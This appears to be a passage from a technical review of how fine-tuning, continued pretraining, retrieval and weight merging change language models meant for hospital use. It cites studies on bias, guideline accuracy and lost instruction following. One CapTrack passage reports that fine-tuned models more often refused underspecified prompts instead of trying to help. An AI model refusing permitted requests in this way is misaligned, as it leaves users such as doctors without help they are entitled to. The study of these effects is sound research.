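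Chang and colleagues also looked for evidence that the method counters inherited noise. Its average gain over PiSSA on language tasks was 3.3 points for T5, which learned from noisy web text, and 1.1 points for RoBERTa, whose training text was cleaner. The models also differ in architecture, so the training text may not explain the difference in gains. In another test, the method kept three classes of sentence pairs better separated when one class was 100 times as common as another.

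None of these experiments measured social bias, although "BA" stands for "bias-alleviating". The consistency term might preserve a stereotype, since it penalises any departure from the original model, including one that would correct it. Ding and colleagues' results also give little support to the premise that LoRA makes bias worse.

### Targeting the worst-served groups

Another approach is to find the groups that a model represents worst and fine-tune it on data about them. Czolgowski and Iyasele (2026) tried this in *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models*, using answers to the World Values Survey. They asked models to answer as 63 kinds of people, who differed in country (China, Slovakia or the United States), sex, age and education. The test question was how important God is in the person's life, on a scale from 1 to 10.

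They compared the model's answers with those of real people using the distance

$$\hat{W}_1 = \frac{1}{9} \sum_{k=1}^{9} \left| F_{\text{people}}(k) - F_{\text{model}}(k) \right|,$$

where $F(k)$ is the share of answers that are $k$ or lower. The distance is 0 if the two sets of answers have the same distribution, and 1 if all the people answer 1 and the model always answers 10.

For each model, they picked the five worst-served groups and trained a LoRA adapter on those groups' answers to about 200 non-religious questions. The five groups were all American for Bielik-11B, a Polish model, and all Chinese for Qwen3-4B. The table shows the average change in distance on the question about God.

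| Groups | Bielik-11B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| The five targeted groups | −16.8% | +13.9% |
| Other American groups | +6.3% | −13.5% |
| Other Chinese groups | +50.2% | +27.6% |
| Slovak groups | −10.4% | +1.6% |

The improvement for Bielik's five target groups was statistically significant, but the deterioration for Qwen's was not (p = 0.094 after correction for multiple tests). Czolgowski and Iyasele suggest that Qwen may have been too small or its earlier alignment training too strong, but two models are too few to test either explanation. The training data may also have contributed, because it contained only each group's most common answer, so the models could not learn from it how much people within a group disagree.

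Correcting Bielik's bias mostly moved it to other groups. Training on American answers pushed the model's answers about God upwards for everyone. This helped with Slovaks, who are about as religious as Americans in the survey, but not with the much more secular Chinese. The five worst-served groups were all American before training and all Chinese afterwards, but the average change across the 58 non-target groups was not statistically significant. A hospital that corrects a bias against one group of patients should therefore check each of the other groups separately.

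### Supplying current documents

The usual alternative to retraining a model with outdated facts is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search program finds passages relevant to the question and adds them to the prompt. When a guideline changes, a hospital only has to replace the document.

Giuffrè, Pugliese and colleagues (2025), in *From Guidelines to Real‐Time Conversation*, compared fine-tuning with retrieval on the European guideline for treating hepatitis C. They fine-tuned GPT-4 Turbo on the guideline's text and then on questions and answers derived from it. For retrieval, they gave the original model either the most relevant paragraph or the ten most relevant. Two panels of four liver specialists judged the answers to 15 questions, and the members of one panel had helped write the guideline. The researchers also tested whether the models chose the right drugs for 25 simulated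 patients.

| Share correct | Original model | Fine-tuned | One paragraph | Ten paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, judged by guideline authors | 37% | 72% | 82% | 92% |
| Questions, judged by other specialists | 50% | 77% | 60% | 93% |
| Simulated patients (median of ten runs) | 24% | 66% | 58% | 76% |

Retrieval with ten paragraphs did best on all three measures, but retrieval with only one paragraph did worse than fine-tuning on two of them. The researchers used the same 15 questions to decide how to divide up the guideline and how many paragraphs to retrieve, so the first two rows probably overstate retrieval's performance, and the simulated patients are a fairer test.

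By contrast, *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, 2026) found a larger gain from medical fine-tuning than from retrieval on 1,273 medical exam questions. The general model, Gemma 3 4B, answered 46.4% correctly, and its medical version, MedGemma 4B, answered 53.3%. Adding retrieved passages changed these scores to 47.3% and 51.4%, but neither change was statistically significant.

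The difference probably comes more from the documents than from the models. The hepatitis C guideline contained the answers to the questions. Buskila's passages were explanations from a different exam, and many of the questions required reasoning about a patient more than recalling a fact. A 4-billion-parameter model may also struggle to use three extra passages.

Multi-step retrieval can help even a model already tuned for medicine. In *Multi-step retrieval and reasoning improves radiology question answering with large language models*, four clinically tuned models averaged 67% on radiology questions, both on their own and with conventional retrieval, and 75% when they could search and reason in several steps. But the systematic review *Fine-Tuning, Retrieval-Augmented Generation, and Hybrid Adaptation of Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making* found fine-tuning most effective for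 narrow classification tasks with plenty of labelled data.

Retrieval also depends on what the search finds. Vladika and colleagues improved models' answers to questions about medical evidence by adding the first result from PubMed, a database of medical papers. But the first result may be out of date, so they recommend ranking results by date and quality. A model can also give a wrong or incomplete answer when it has the right document. In tests by Zeng and colleagues where one recommendation replaced another, 94.5% of Qwen3 4B's answers reflected the change but only 41.1% included all of it. The old recommendation was also in the prompt, so the hospital should probably remove superseded guidelines from the collection it searches.

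### Changing an association or only its expression

A remedy has changed the underlying association if the improvement persists when the prompt is reworded, the task changes and the model is trained further. Otherwise, it may have changed only how the association appears in the model's output.

Retrieval, like the debiasing prompts that Sivakumar and colleagues tested, changes a model's output but not its weights, so the old answer can return whenever the search finds nothing useful. Choosing different pretraining data could stop an association from forming, but a hospital can't change the data a finished model was trained on.

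Fine-tuning does not always remove an inherited association. LoRA leaves the original weights unchanged, so they still contain the association. It trains a small addition that only has to counteract the association in the contexts the training data covers. *Conflict-Resolving and Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Generalized Knowledge Editing with Multiple Updates* (2026) tested this by using LoRA to update facts in Qwen3 4B. The model still gave the old answer to 9.8% of reworded questions on one set of facts and 6.8% on another. The paper's own method, designed to suppress old answers, reduced this to 1.3% and 2.2%. Rebalanced data has the same limitation if it covers only some of the contexts in which a bias appears.

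Jin and colleagues provide the best evidence of a deeper change. After upstream mitigation, the hate speech classifier's predictions depended little on words that name a group, and they continued to depend little on them throughout downstream training, which had no penalty for bias. The gradient of this dependence with respect to the weights was also small, so small changes to the weights were less likely to bring the bias back.

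Corrected facts seem to be less durable. *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) examined models in which researchers had edited individual facts by changing selected weights. Later fine-tuning on unrelated data usually weakened the edits. A hospital that wants to correct facts by editing weights should therefore do it after domain training and retest the corrections whenever it retrains the model.

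## Continued pretraining on raw text: lost instruction following and its repair

Later training can undo instruction tuning in much the same way that it can undo a factual correction. The risk is highest when a hospital continues pretraining a model on raw notes, because those notes contain no requests to an assistant.

### Why raw text weakens instruction following

*On the Effect of Instruction Tuning Loss on Generalization* (2025) points out that predicting the next token is a different goal from following instructions. Training on raw notes therefore does not correct a decline in instruction following.

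Some notes also directly weaken instruction following. Suppose a note contains a questionnaire that lists "Does the patient smoke?" just before "Does the patient drink alcohol?". An assistant should answer the first question, but training on each such form teaches the model to continue with the next question, making it a little less likely to answer.

Instruction tuning moves a model's weights away from those that best predict ordinary documents. When next-token training resumes on raw text, moving the weights part of the way back is probably one quick way to lower the loss. This does not apply to a base model, which has no instruction tuning to undo.

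### What a billion tokens of news did to Llama 3

Jindal, Badrinath and colleagues (2024), in *Balancing Continuous Pre-Training and Instruction Fine-Tuning*, tested this by training the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3 8B on the same text. They collected about 2 million news articles from December 2023 to September 2024, so that neither version had seen them before. The last column of the table shows a repair they applied to the base model after its news training.

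| Test | Instruction-tuned, original | After 100 million tokens | After 1 billion tokens | Base model after 1 billion tokens, repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, share of instructions (loose) | 53.4 | 45.7 | 41.0 | 57.8 |
| IFEval, share of whole prompts (strict) | 35.3 | 29.2 | 22.6 | 37.5 |
| MMLU | 63.8 | 66.0 | 65.5 | 67.5 |
| GSM8K, answer in any format | 75.1 | 69.2 | 68.0 | 73.2 |
| GSM8K, answer in the required format | 75.0 | 65.4 | 55.4 | 49.5 |

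MMLU is a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, and GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. The instruction-tuned model's MMLU score rose slightly while its IFEval score fell by 12 points, so it had not become worse at everything. It did lose some reasoning ability, as its score on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam that requires more reasoning, fell from 39.7 to 35.5.

More than 60% of the drop in the loose IFEval score came in the first 100 million tokens, so training on even a modest archive of notes could cause much of the loss. The base model's IFEval score was already low and stayed at about 20.

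The damage is sometimes smaller. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) found only low to moderate forgetting in recent models after continued pretraining on domain text.

### Adding the instruction tuning back

The repair uses only addition and subtraction. Let $\theta_B$ be the weights of the base model and $\theta_I$ those of its instruction-tuned version. Their difference is

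$$r = \theta_I - \theta_B,$$

which Jindal and colleagues call the instruction residual. Training the base model on domain text changes its weights by some amount $\delta$. Adding the residual then gives

$$(\theta_B + \delta) + r = \theta_I + \delta.$$

The repaired model is therefore the original instruction-tuned model, $\theta_I$, plus the change the base model learned from the domain text. Training $\theta_I$ directly on that text also adds a change, but one that is likely to partly reverse $r$. The base model never contained $r$, so there was nothing for its training to reverse.

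The idea is older than this experiment. Ilharco and colleagues had proposed "task vectors", the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its pretrained original, and showed that adding or subtracting them can add or remove a skill. *Chat Vector* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2023) applied this to instruction following in new languages, and *RE-Adapt* (Fleshman and Van Durme, 2024) used the same subtraction for new domains. *Chat Vector* had shown that instruction following is portable between related models a year before Jindal and colleagues described themselves as the first to discover it.

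It is not obvious that two sets of changes should still work when added together. Let $f(\theta)$ be some measure of the model's behaviour, such as the log-probability of a good answer. For small changes,

$$f(\theta_B + \delta + r) - f(\theta_B) \approx \left[f(\theta_B + \delta) - f(\theta_B)\right] + \left[f(\theta_B + r) - f(\theta_B)\right] + \delta^{\top} H r,$$

where $H$ is the matrix of second derivatives of $f$ at $\theta_B$. The two brackets are the separate effects of domain training and instruction tuning. The last term is the interference between them. It is small if both changes are small, or if they affect the answer through different weights. The method should therefore work best after moderate domain training, and become less reliable the further the base model moves. It also requires two models with the same architecture and a common origin, since otherwise a given weight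 does not play the same role in both.

### What the repair missed

The repaired Llama 3 did better on IFEval than the original instruction-tuned model, but much worse on GSM8K when answers had to be in a specified format. On roughly a quarter of the problems, it found the right number but wrote it in the wrong format.

Adding the residual does not seem to cause this gap by itself. When Jindal and colleagues added the Llama 3.1 residual to a Llama 3 base model that had not trained on the news, it scored 75.1 on GSM8K for answers in any format and 75.0 for answers in the required format. The news training opened a gap even in the base model, whose scores fell from about 49 on both measures to 47.1 for any format and 39.0 for the required one.

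One likely reason is that the two tests convey the format differently. IFEval states its requirements in words, while the GSM8K prompt shows five solved problems for the model to imitate. News training may have weakened this kind of imitation, and the residual could not restore it because it came from two models that had never lost it. But the gap is much wider in the repaired model than in the base model, so interference probably also contributed.

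A hospital's repaired model could likewise score well on IFEval and still fail to follow the layout of the sample discharge summaries in its prompt, so the hospital would have to test that separately.

### Moving instruction tuning between model versions

A residual from one version of a model can sometimes work on another. Adding the Llama 3.1 residual to the Llama 3 base model gave an IFEval score of 57.2, above the 53.4 of Llama 3's own instruction-tuned version. Adding the Llama 3 residual to the Llama 3.1 base model gave 48.3, below the 54.8 of the official instruction-tuned Llama 3.1.

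The method also improved DocChat, which another developer had built from the Llama 3 base model to answer questions about documents. Its IFEval score rose from 38.3 to 49.6 with the Llama 3 residual and to 56.7 with the Llama 3.1 residual. A hospital might therefore be able to repair a medical model that someone else trained, provided the model was built from a well-known base model.

The method worked poorly for smaller models. At 1.5 billion parameters, adding the Qwen2 residual to the Qwen2.5 base model lowered its IFEval score from 28.2 to 26.5, while the official instruction-tuned version scored 39.1. The paper's claim that models with a residual always outperform their base models is therefore true of the overall averages but not of instruction following.

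The main practical obstacle is that the subtraction requires both original models. A hospital cannot compute $r$ if the developer has published only the instruction-tuned version.

### Whether the repaired model keeps the new knowledge

Jindal and colleagues did not test their models' knowledge of the news, so their results don't show whether the repaired model remembered any of it. Fleshman and Van Durme trained three models on news articles from 2020, using a variant of LoRA, and then tested them with questions about those articles and unrelated general questions. The table gives the percentage of responses that contained the exact reference answer.

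| Model | Questions | Instruction-tuned original | Trained directly on the news | Base model trained, then difference added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | News | 19 | 22 | 27 |
| Llama 3 8B | Unrelated | 34 | 22 | 34 |
| Mistral 7B | News | 16 | 21 | 22 |
| Mistral 7B | Unrelated | 22 | 13 | 23 |
| Gemma 7B | News | 9 | 18 | 18 |
| Gemma 7B | Unrelated | 12 | 12 | 17 |

Adding the difference avoided the losses on unrelated questions and kept the gains on the news. However, Fleshman and Van Durme added both the news training and the instruction tuning at half strength, while they tested the directly trained models at full strength. They also found that weakening Llama 3's instruction tuning, with no further training, improved its answers to unrelated questions. Part of the method's advantage therefore probably comes from the reduced strength.

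The method can also complement retrieval. When the prompt already contained the right news article, the news training still raised the share of exact answers from 58% to 64% for Llama 3, from 56% to 60% for Mistral and from 53% to 56% for Gemma. On another dataset, with questions that GPT-4 could not answer without outside information, the method gave little or no gain when the prompt contained the right passage.

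### Refusals and the wrong language

Huang and colleagues looked at safety as well as helpfulness. They trained Llama 2 13B on 3.1 billion tokens of Traditional Chinese text and compared several ways of turning the model into an assistant. They used GPT-4 to rate answers to 80 questions on a scale from 0 to 10, and GPT-3.5 to classify whether answers to risky prompts were unsafe. The table shows two of the seven risk categories, with 200 prompts in each.

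| How they built the assistant | Answer quality | Unsafe, insults | Unsafe, crimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 6.13 | 66.0% | 37.5% |
| Chat model, Chinese text, fine-tuning | 6.46 | 13.0% | 14.5% |
| Base model, Chinese text, chat vector | 7.03 | 13.5% | 8.0% |
| Base model, Chinese text, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.37 | 7.5% | 2.5% |

The chat vector is the same difference $r$, taken from Llama 2 and its Chat version. Fine-tuning on about 80,000 examples written by GPT-4 taught the model to answer questions but not to refuse harmful requests reliably. The chat vector restored many of these refusals, even though Llama 2's safety training was mainly in English. A hospital that does its own instruction tuning after continued pretraining should therefore not assume that the resulting model will be safe.

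But the vector could also carry over unwanted behavior. When Huang and colleagues added it to a different Chinese model that had not been fine-tuned, only 21% of the answers to the safety prompts were in Chinese, and most of the rest were in English. Adding the vector at half strength raised the Chinese share to nearly 100%, but the quality rating fell from 7.07 to 4.61 and the share of unsafe answers about insults rose from 2.5% to 47.5%. When the model had first been fine-tuned in Chinese, half strength gave good results on all three measures.

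More recent work has kept this combination. *EstLLM* (2026) trained an Estonian model on raw text, then on instructions and preferences, and only then added a scaled chat vector. *GIFT* (2026) tries to make the two changes more compatible while the base model trains, by weighting each token's loss according to the instruction-tuned version's confidence in that token.

### How strongly to apply the domain training

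The size of the domain change is also adjustable after training. Instead of $\theta_I + \delta$, a hospital can use

$$\theta_I + \lambda \delta,$$

with $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Guerra, Paes and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Full-Weight LoRA with Domain and Task Adapter Scaling for Question Answering*, tried values from 0.1 to 1 on about 17,000 Portuguese reports from oil drilling. They scored each model by how similar its answers were to reference answers. Compared with full strength, the best partial strength added 3.1 points for Qwen2.5 7B, which reached 71.9%, and 5.3 points for Llama 3.1 8B, which reached 68.5%. Training the LoRA addition on the base model and moving it to the instruction-tuned one also worked better than training the instruction-tuned model directly.

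The gains from scaling may be overstated, because Guerra and colleagues compared scaling strengths on the same questions they used to report the results. The similarity score also doesn't measure whether an answer follows instructions. But trying several values of $\lambda$ requires no further training, so a hospital could easily do this on its own validation questions.

### The German medical models

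Doll and colleagues merged each of their German medical models with its instruction-tuned original by spherical interpolation, which follows an arc between two sets of weights instead of a straight line. For models whose weights are close together, it gives nearly the same result as a weighted average:

$$(1 - t)\,\theta_I + t\,(\theta_I + \delta') = \theta_I + t\,\delta',$$

where $\delta'$ is the change from training the instruction-tuned model directly. Merging is therefore close to choosing a smaller $\lambda$. It weakens everything the medical training changed, both the new knowledge and the damage. The researchers varied $t$ between layers, with a typical value of about 0.5.

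Average scores on the four German medical tests rose in all three models:

| Model | Original | After medical training | After merging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 49.7 | 56.3 | 56.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59.1 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Mistral Small 24B | 71.9 | 73.5 | 74.9 |

Medical content accounts for only part of this gain. Training Qwen on the same amount of random German web text, under 1% of it medical, raised its average to 61.7. That increase is almost half of the one from the medical text, and the random text did slightly better on translated medical exam questions.

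A judging model also compared full answers to medical questions. It rated the merged Qwen model's answers better than the original's in 66% of cases, and better than those of the much larger original Mistral Small in 31%, up from 9% before Qwen's medical training. But it rated the original Mistral Small above the merged version. Mistral Small's score on German school mathematics also fell from 65.0 to 53.8 after medical training and recovered only to 56.9 after merging, while the two smaller models improved.

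Doll and colleagues conclude that merging restored instruction following, but they did not measure this directly with a test like IFEval. They also left the unmerged models out of the comparison of full answers because that task requires instruction following. The results show that the merged 7-billion-parameter models were useful assistants, but not how much of their ability to follow instructions they had lost or recovered.

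Merging did not restore everything. The merged Mistral 7B mixed languages in 207 of 216 answers, compared with 12 for the original. Qwen showed no such increase, so the problem may depend on how well the starting model handles German. Both smaller models left out less information and made up fewer facts, but their answers became wordier, which the researchers attribute to the style of the medical texts. A hospital might accept longer answers with fewer omissions, but not answers that switch languages.

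### Turning domain text into instructions

Another solution is to add requests and answers to the training text. In *Instruction Pre-Training*, Cheng, Gu and colleagues (2024) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to read a passage and write roughly five questions or tasks, with answers based on the passage. They added these pairs to each passage and continued pretraining the Llama 3 8B base model on the combined text, computing the loss on every token.

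On five biomedical tasks, the model averaged 61.3%, compared with 58.4% after training on the unchanged passages and 53.6% before any extra training. On five financial tasks, the corresponding figures were 74.7%, 72.0% and 70.1%. Both kinds of training also included general instructions unrelated to the domain.

These general instructions may explain much of the improvement. When Cheng and colleagues removed the domain text and kept only the general instructions, the model scored 58.6% in biomedicine and 73.3% in finance. Adding raw domain text to the instructions did not improve these scores, but adding domain text with questions attached did. Cheng and colleagues did not test whether the method protects an existing assistant, since they started with a base model and did not use IFEval.

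*IKnow* (Zhang, Mai and Flek, 2025) describes a method for hospitals and other organizations that have the instruction-tuned model but not its base model. It turns each sentence of the domain text into an exchange between a user and an assistant. In one version, the user gives a sentence with a missing word or phrase and the assistant fills it in. In another, the user asks the assistant to identify the subject, verb and object of each statement, or to turn them back into a sentence. A standard grammar parser prepares the examples, so the method doesn't need a second language model.

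They tried three versions of this on two small models and two sets of documents, with both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The models then had to answer questions about the documents from memory. The new formats beat ordinary next-token training in 19 of 24 comparisons. Most differences were small, but in one case, full fine-tuning on raw news articles cut Llama 3.2 3B's score from 34.7 to 0.2, which means it had practically stopped giving usable answers. With the new formats, it scored between 35.5 and 36.8.

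All five exceptions came from the same Llama model trained with LoRA. In that setup, ordinary next-token training on the news articles scored 37.2, better than two of the three new formats. Training on raw text is therefore not always harmful when the weights change only a little. Each result comes from a single training run on a model of at most 3 billion parameters, and the tests measured only overlap with reference answers. Filling in missing words may preserve a model's tendency to respond to a user, but it provides little training in keeping to a word limit or refusing a request.

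### Which stage should come first

Jindal and colleagues' results suggest training on domain text first and adding instruction tuning afterwards. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue for the reverse order in *Instruction-tuned Language Models are Better Knowledge Learners*. They reason that documents pack many facts into complicated sentences, and that a model that has already practised answering questions will be better at storing those facts in a form it can use.

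They tested this with Wikipedia articles about films from 2023, which Llama 2 had mostly not seen. The goal was to answer questions about 256 new articles from memory. For practice, they used other articles along with questions about them. The main results for the 7-billion-parameter model were:

| Order of training | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No extra training | 9.5% |
| New articles only | 27.6% |
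| All articles, then practice questions | 30.3% |
| Practice questions and all articles mixed together | 39.4% |
| Practice questions, then questions with their articles, then new articles | 48.1% |

Order mattered even within the practice material. A model trained on all repetitions of a question before the matching article later answered 38.2% of the test questions correctly, compared with 27.2% when the article came first. Training on questions from other subjects also helped, so a hospital would not necessarily need questions about its own notes. But the original model answered 72.2% correctly when it had the article in its prompt, so retrieval was still far more accurate than training in any of these orders.

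The two papers that Doll and colleagues cite as conflicting measured different things. Jindal and colleagues measured how well a model follows instructions after training, while Jiang and colleagues measured how many new facts it could recall in short answers. Jiang and colleagues also noticed the problem that Jindal and colleagues describe. After several passes through raw documents, their models had trouble keeping to the question-and-answer format, so the researchers mixed 64 question-answer pairs into that stage of training.

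A hospital could try to get both benefits by training a base model on questions, then on its notes, and then adding the instruction residual. None of the experiments above tested this combination. If the base model is unavailable, mixing questions or instructions into the notes seems safer than training on raw text alone.

Domain text may be even more useful during the original pretraining. In 2026 experiments, researchers tested this on 1-billion-parameter models with three collections of specialist text (chemistry, written music and mathematical proofs), each about 300 million tokens. Making this text 1% to 5% of the pretraining data, and then fine-tuning on it as usual, gave lower loss on unseen specialist text than using it only for fine-tuning. The best improvements were between 0.8% and 2.0%. The models also forgot less general text during fine-tuning, probably because they had less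 left to learn and their weights needed to change less. Mixing general text into the fine-tuning data did not produce the same benefit.

These experiments did not measure instruction following. The advantage also depended on having enough domain text. With only 3 million tokens, a long pretraining run repeated the text so often that the model memorised it and did worse on new examples. With 30 million tokens, it was better to add the text only in the last tenth of pretraining.

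Pretraining its own model would rarely be worthwhile for a hospital. The researchers estimated that a specialised 1-billion-parameter model would become cheaper overall than a fine-tuned 3-billion-parameter one only after processing about a trillion tokens. That is over 300 million discharge summaries, at 3,200 tokens for each set of notes and its summary.

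## Supervised fine-tuning on domain examples: which behaviours change

When a hospital fine-tunes an assistant, worked examples avoid one problem of raw notes because each example contains a request and an answer. But the answers in a domain dataset tend to resemble each other. If every answer is a 200-word discharge summary in English prose, the model learns to write discharge summaries, and it may also learn to answer every other request with a short passage of English prose.

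### How a uniform format spreads

Wang, Si and colleagues (2022), in *Two-stage LLM Fine-tuning with Less Specialization and More Generalization*, called this effect "format specialization". They fine-tuned mT5, a multilingual base model with 13 billion parameters, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, answering only "True" or "False". They then gave the model general knowledge questions, with one worked example in the prompt. After 300 training steps, 90% of its answers were "True" or "False". After 500 steps, it also gave one of these two answers to over 99% of requests for a German translation. When asked to summarise a report on a Grand Prix, the model answered "True".

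The model learned the format before it learned the task. To show this, Wang and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, so that the data could teach the format but nothing about which answer was right. They then compared the gradient on the shuffled data, $g_{\text{format}}$, with the gradient $g$ on the real data:

$$\cos(g, g_{\text{format}}) = \frac{g \cdot g_{\text{format}}}{\lVert g \rVert \, \lVert g_{\text{format}} \rVert}.$$

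This value was close to 1 at the first step, so almost everything the model learned from the real data at that point was format. After 400 steps the value had fallen to about 0.2.

A simple model of the gradient shows why format comes first. Suppose the gradient on example $i$ is $s + d_i$, where $s$ is the part that all examples share and $d_i$ is the part specific to that example. The average over $n$ examples is

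$$\bar{g} = s + \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i.$$

If the specific parts point in unrelated directions, their average shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$, while $s$ keeps its full size. Early in training, the model therefore mostly learns what the answers have in common, such as their length, language, layout and tone. If the dataset contains only medical requests, the loss does not penalise the model for applying these habits to other requests.

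Shi, Kou and Zhou (2026), in *InstructReplay*, measured the effect in three recent instruction-tuned models of 3 to 4 billion parameters. They trained the models on 9,600 questions and answers about facts from biomedical articles, and separately on 9,600 about energy and engineering. The training answers averaged about 30 tokens, while the models' own answers to general requests averaged about 340 before this training. The table shows the average change after one pass through the data.

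| Test | Change in accuracy (points) | Typical answer before (words) | Typical answer after (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | −44.9 | 190 | 20 |
| Mathematics (MATH-500) | −28.0 | 242 | 42 |
| Reasoning (BIG-Bench Hard) | −36.0 | 122 | 54 |
| Programming (HumanEval+) | −30.5 | 46 | 23 |
| MMLU | −0.4 | none | none |

MMLU scores hardly changed because the researchers compared the probabilities of the answer options, so the model didn't have to write anything. A hospital that relied on such a test would have missed the damage to instruction following. SmolLM3's IFEval score fell from 71% to 9% after biomedical training, the worst of the results averaged in the table.

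In one IFEval prompt, the model must write a letter to a friend, all in lower case, urging them to vote. The original SmolLM3 wrote a 155-word letter in lower case. The fine-tuned model wrote "Please go and vote in the upcoming election." This reply is a single sentence, like the short training answers, and its capital P breaks the lower-case instruction.

The pass rate fell by at least 55 points on instructions that required a certain structure or specific content, such as a fixed opening or ending, but by only 11 points on those that set a length. On the reasoning test, the share of answers from which a program could not extract a result rose from 6% to 45%.

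Shi and colleagues also compared 60 models adapted by various methods. The more a method shortened a model's answers, the more accuracy the model lost, with rank correlations of 0.77 on IFEval, 0.81 on mathematics and 0.84 on reasoning. Answers much longer than the original model's also failed more often, so a change in length is probably a sign that the model has moved away from its old way of answering, rather than the cause of the lost accuracy.

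SFT can also make answers longer. *On the Robustness of Answer Formats in Medical Reasoning Models* (2025) found that medical models trained with SFT wrote answers of about 1,000 to 3,000 tokens. That fits the same account if their training answers contained long reasoning. *Brevity is the soul of sustainability* (2025) reports a result that is harder to explain. Fine-tuning the wordy Phi-3-mini on human-written answers with LoRA was meant to shorten its replies, but they became about 25% longer relative to the reference answers. The paper suggests that the training was too light to change the model's usual behaviour, or that it had disrupted the model's ability to stop at the right point.

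### A broader test: CapTrack

IFEval covers only a small part of what users expect from an assistant. Thede, Winzeck and colleagues (2026), in *CapTrack*, combined 28 existing benchmarks into a test of how further training changes a model. They sorted the measures into three groups:

- **What the model can do** when prompted well, including factual knowledge, reasoning and work in other languages.
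- **What it does by default**, including how long its answers are, how it lays them out and whether it answers at all.
- **How it carries out instructions**, including IFEval, prescribed output formats, tool use, citations and conversations of several turns.

They applied the test to seven instruction-tuned models with between 4 and 80 billion parameters: three from the Qwen 3 family, two from Llama 3 and two from Gemma 3. For each of two fields, law and medicine, they trained every model with SFT, with DPO, and with SFT followed by DPO. The SFT data had 60,000 examples, half from the field and half general. The DPO data had 126,000 preference pairs, 40% of them from the field. Each result is a percentage change from the starting model:

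$$\text{change} = 100 \times \frac{\text{score after} - \text{score before}}{\text{score before}}.$$

Expressing each change as a percentage of the starting score makes different measures comparable, but it also makes models with high starting scores look more stable. A loss of 5 points is a 10% change for a model that started at 50 and a 5.6% change for one that started at 90.

The table shows how much some of the measures changed after SFT on the legal data.

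| Measure | Llama | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | −13.5% | −2.9% | −2.1% |
| Covering the relevant points | −14.1% | −18.5% | −0.9% |
| Length of answers | −35.8% | −39.3% | −3.4% |
| Use of bullets, tables and emojis | −41.3% | −46.5% | −6.9% |

In all three families, SFT changed the length and layout of answers more than it changed instruction following. Answers also varied less in length after SFT, as one would expect if the models had learned a standard answer from the data.

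Ability in other languages also fell sharply, by as much as 29.4% in Llama, though it hardly changed in Gemma. Even DPO lowered it by about 9% in some models. The legal data was presumably mostly in English, so language would be another feature the targets had in common, but the experiment did not vary the language to test this.

Thede and colleagues tested how models handle underspecified requests by cutting the last 100 tokens, including the final question, from long prompts. They counted how often the model tried to respond instead of refusing. After legal SFT, this share fell by 17.5% in Llama and by 54.9% in Gemma, while Qwen was not affected. If a doctor pastes in a patient's notes and forgets to add a question, the adapted model may therefore refuse where the original would have tried to help.

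Some of these changes may be welcome. A hospital might want shorter answers without emojis, and a refusal may be safer than a guess when the question is missing. Thede and colleagues also treat changes in default behaviour as trade-offs that depend on the use. The loss in coverage is harder to defend, since a shorter summary is worse if it leaves out a diagnosis.

Llama's 16.6% loss and Gemma's 10.2% loss in multi-turn conversations are also plainly harmful. Both more often ignored the user's earlier messages when answering follow-up questions. In all three families, cited sources supported the answer less often, with losses of 4.6% to 8.2%. Smaller models lost more on citations, but on most measures size made no consistent difference.

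A hospital could easily overlook such changes. For example, after training on legal data, the largest Qwen model scored 0.7% higher on IFEval and 0.4% higher on MMLU-Pro, but its performance in other languages fell by 16.4%.

### Why preference tuning changes less

In CapTrack, DPO changed the models much less than SFT did. That comparison used different data and learning rates for the two methods, so Thede and colleagues repeated it with the same number of examples, share of domain data, learning rate and batch size. The average loss was 12.7% for SFT and 2.7% for DPO.

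They attribute the difference to DPO's frozen reference model, which discourages large departures from the original. The gradient suggests a further reason. For a request $x$ with preferred answer $y^+$ and rejected answer $y^-$, it is

$$\nabla_\theta L_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \sigma(-\beta m) \left[\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y^+ \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(y^- \mid x)\right],$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the preference signal and $m$ measures how much more the model favours $y^+$ over $y^-$ than the reference model does. If both answers are English paragraphs of similar length, the parts of the gradient that favour English paragraphs of that length largely cancel. SFT has no rejected answer to subtract, so those parts remain. The factor $\sigma(-\beta m)$ also shrinks as the model learns the preference, which weakens later updates.

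Although DPO led to lower losses, it does not seem to have taught the models less about the law than SFT did. In the main experiments, scores on a collection of legal tasks rose by an average of 4.3% with DPO, 2.3% with SFT and 4.8% with both across the seven models.

In medicine, a judging model compared each adapted model's answers to patients' questions with those of its starting model. The adapted models won 9% to 42% of the comparisons after SFT alone and 69% to 89% after DPO alone. DPO had an advantage because its data contained preferences about the same kind of question. The judge may also have marked down the shorter answers that SFT tends to produce. Still, a hospital that stopped after SFT could end up with a model that gives patients worse answers than the original.

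DPO after SFT also reversed some of the damage. Llama's loss in instruction following shrank from 13.5% to 1.7%, and its coverage of relevant points went from 14.1% below the original level to 4.8% above it. Thede and colleagues warn that a recovered score does not prove that the behaviour has recovered, since a model could raise its coverage by padding its answers. The scores also don't establish whether SFT had removed the ability or only changed when the model uses it.

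Reinforcement learning gave results closer to DPO's. The researchers used it to train three mid-sized models on about 41,000 legal examples, and the models lost around 4% on average. Llama again lost more on instruction following and output formats.

### The remedies that CapTrack tested

Training the mid-sized models on general data instead of the legal mixture did no less harm overall. Thede and colleagues tested this with the same amount of Tulu 3, a public collection of general instructions and preferences. Tulu 3 gave better results on output formats and coverage, but slightly worse results on mathematics, reasoning and instruction following. Removing the general half of the legal mixture also had mixed effects.

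The general examples came from public datasets, so these tests don't cover training on the starting model's own answers. They do suggest that a dataset isn't harmful just because it is about law or medicine. The gradient argument supports the same conclusion, since a general dataset can be as uniform in style as a medical one.

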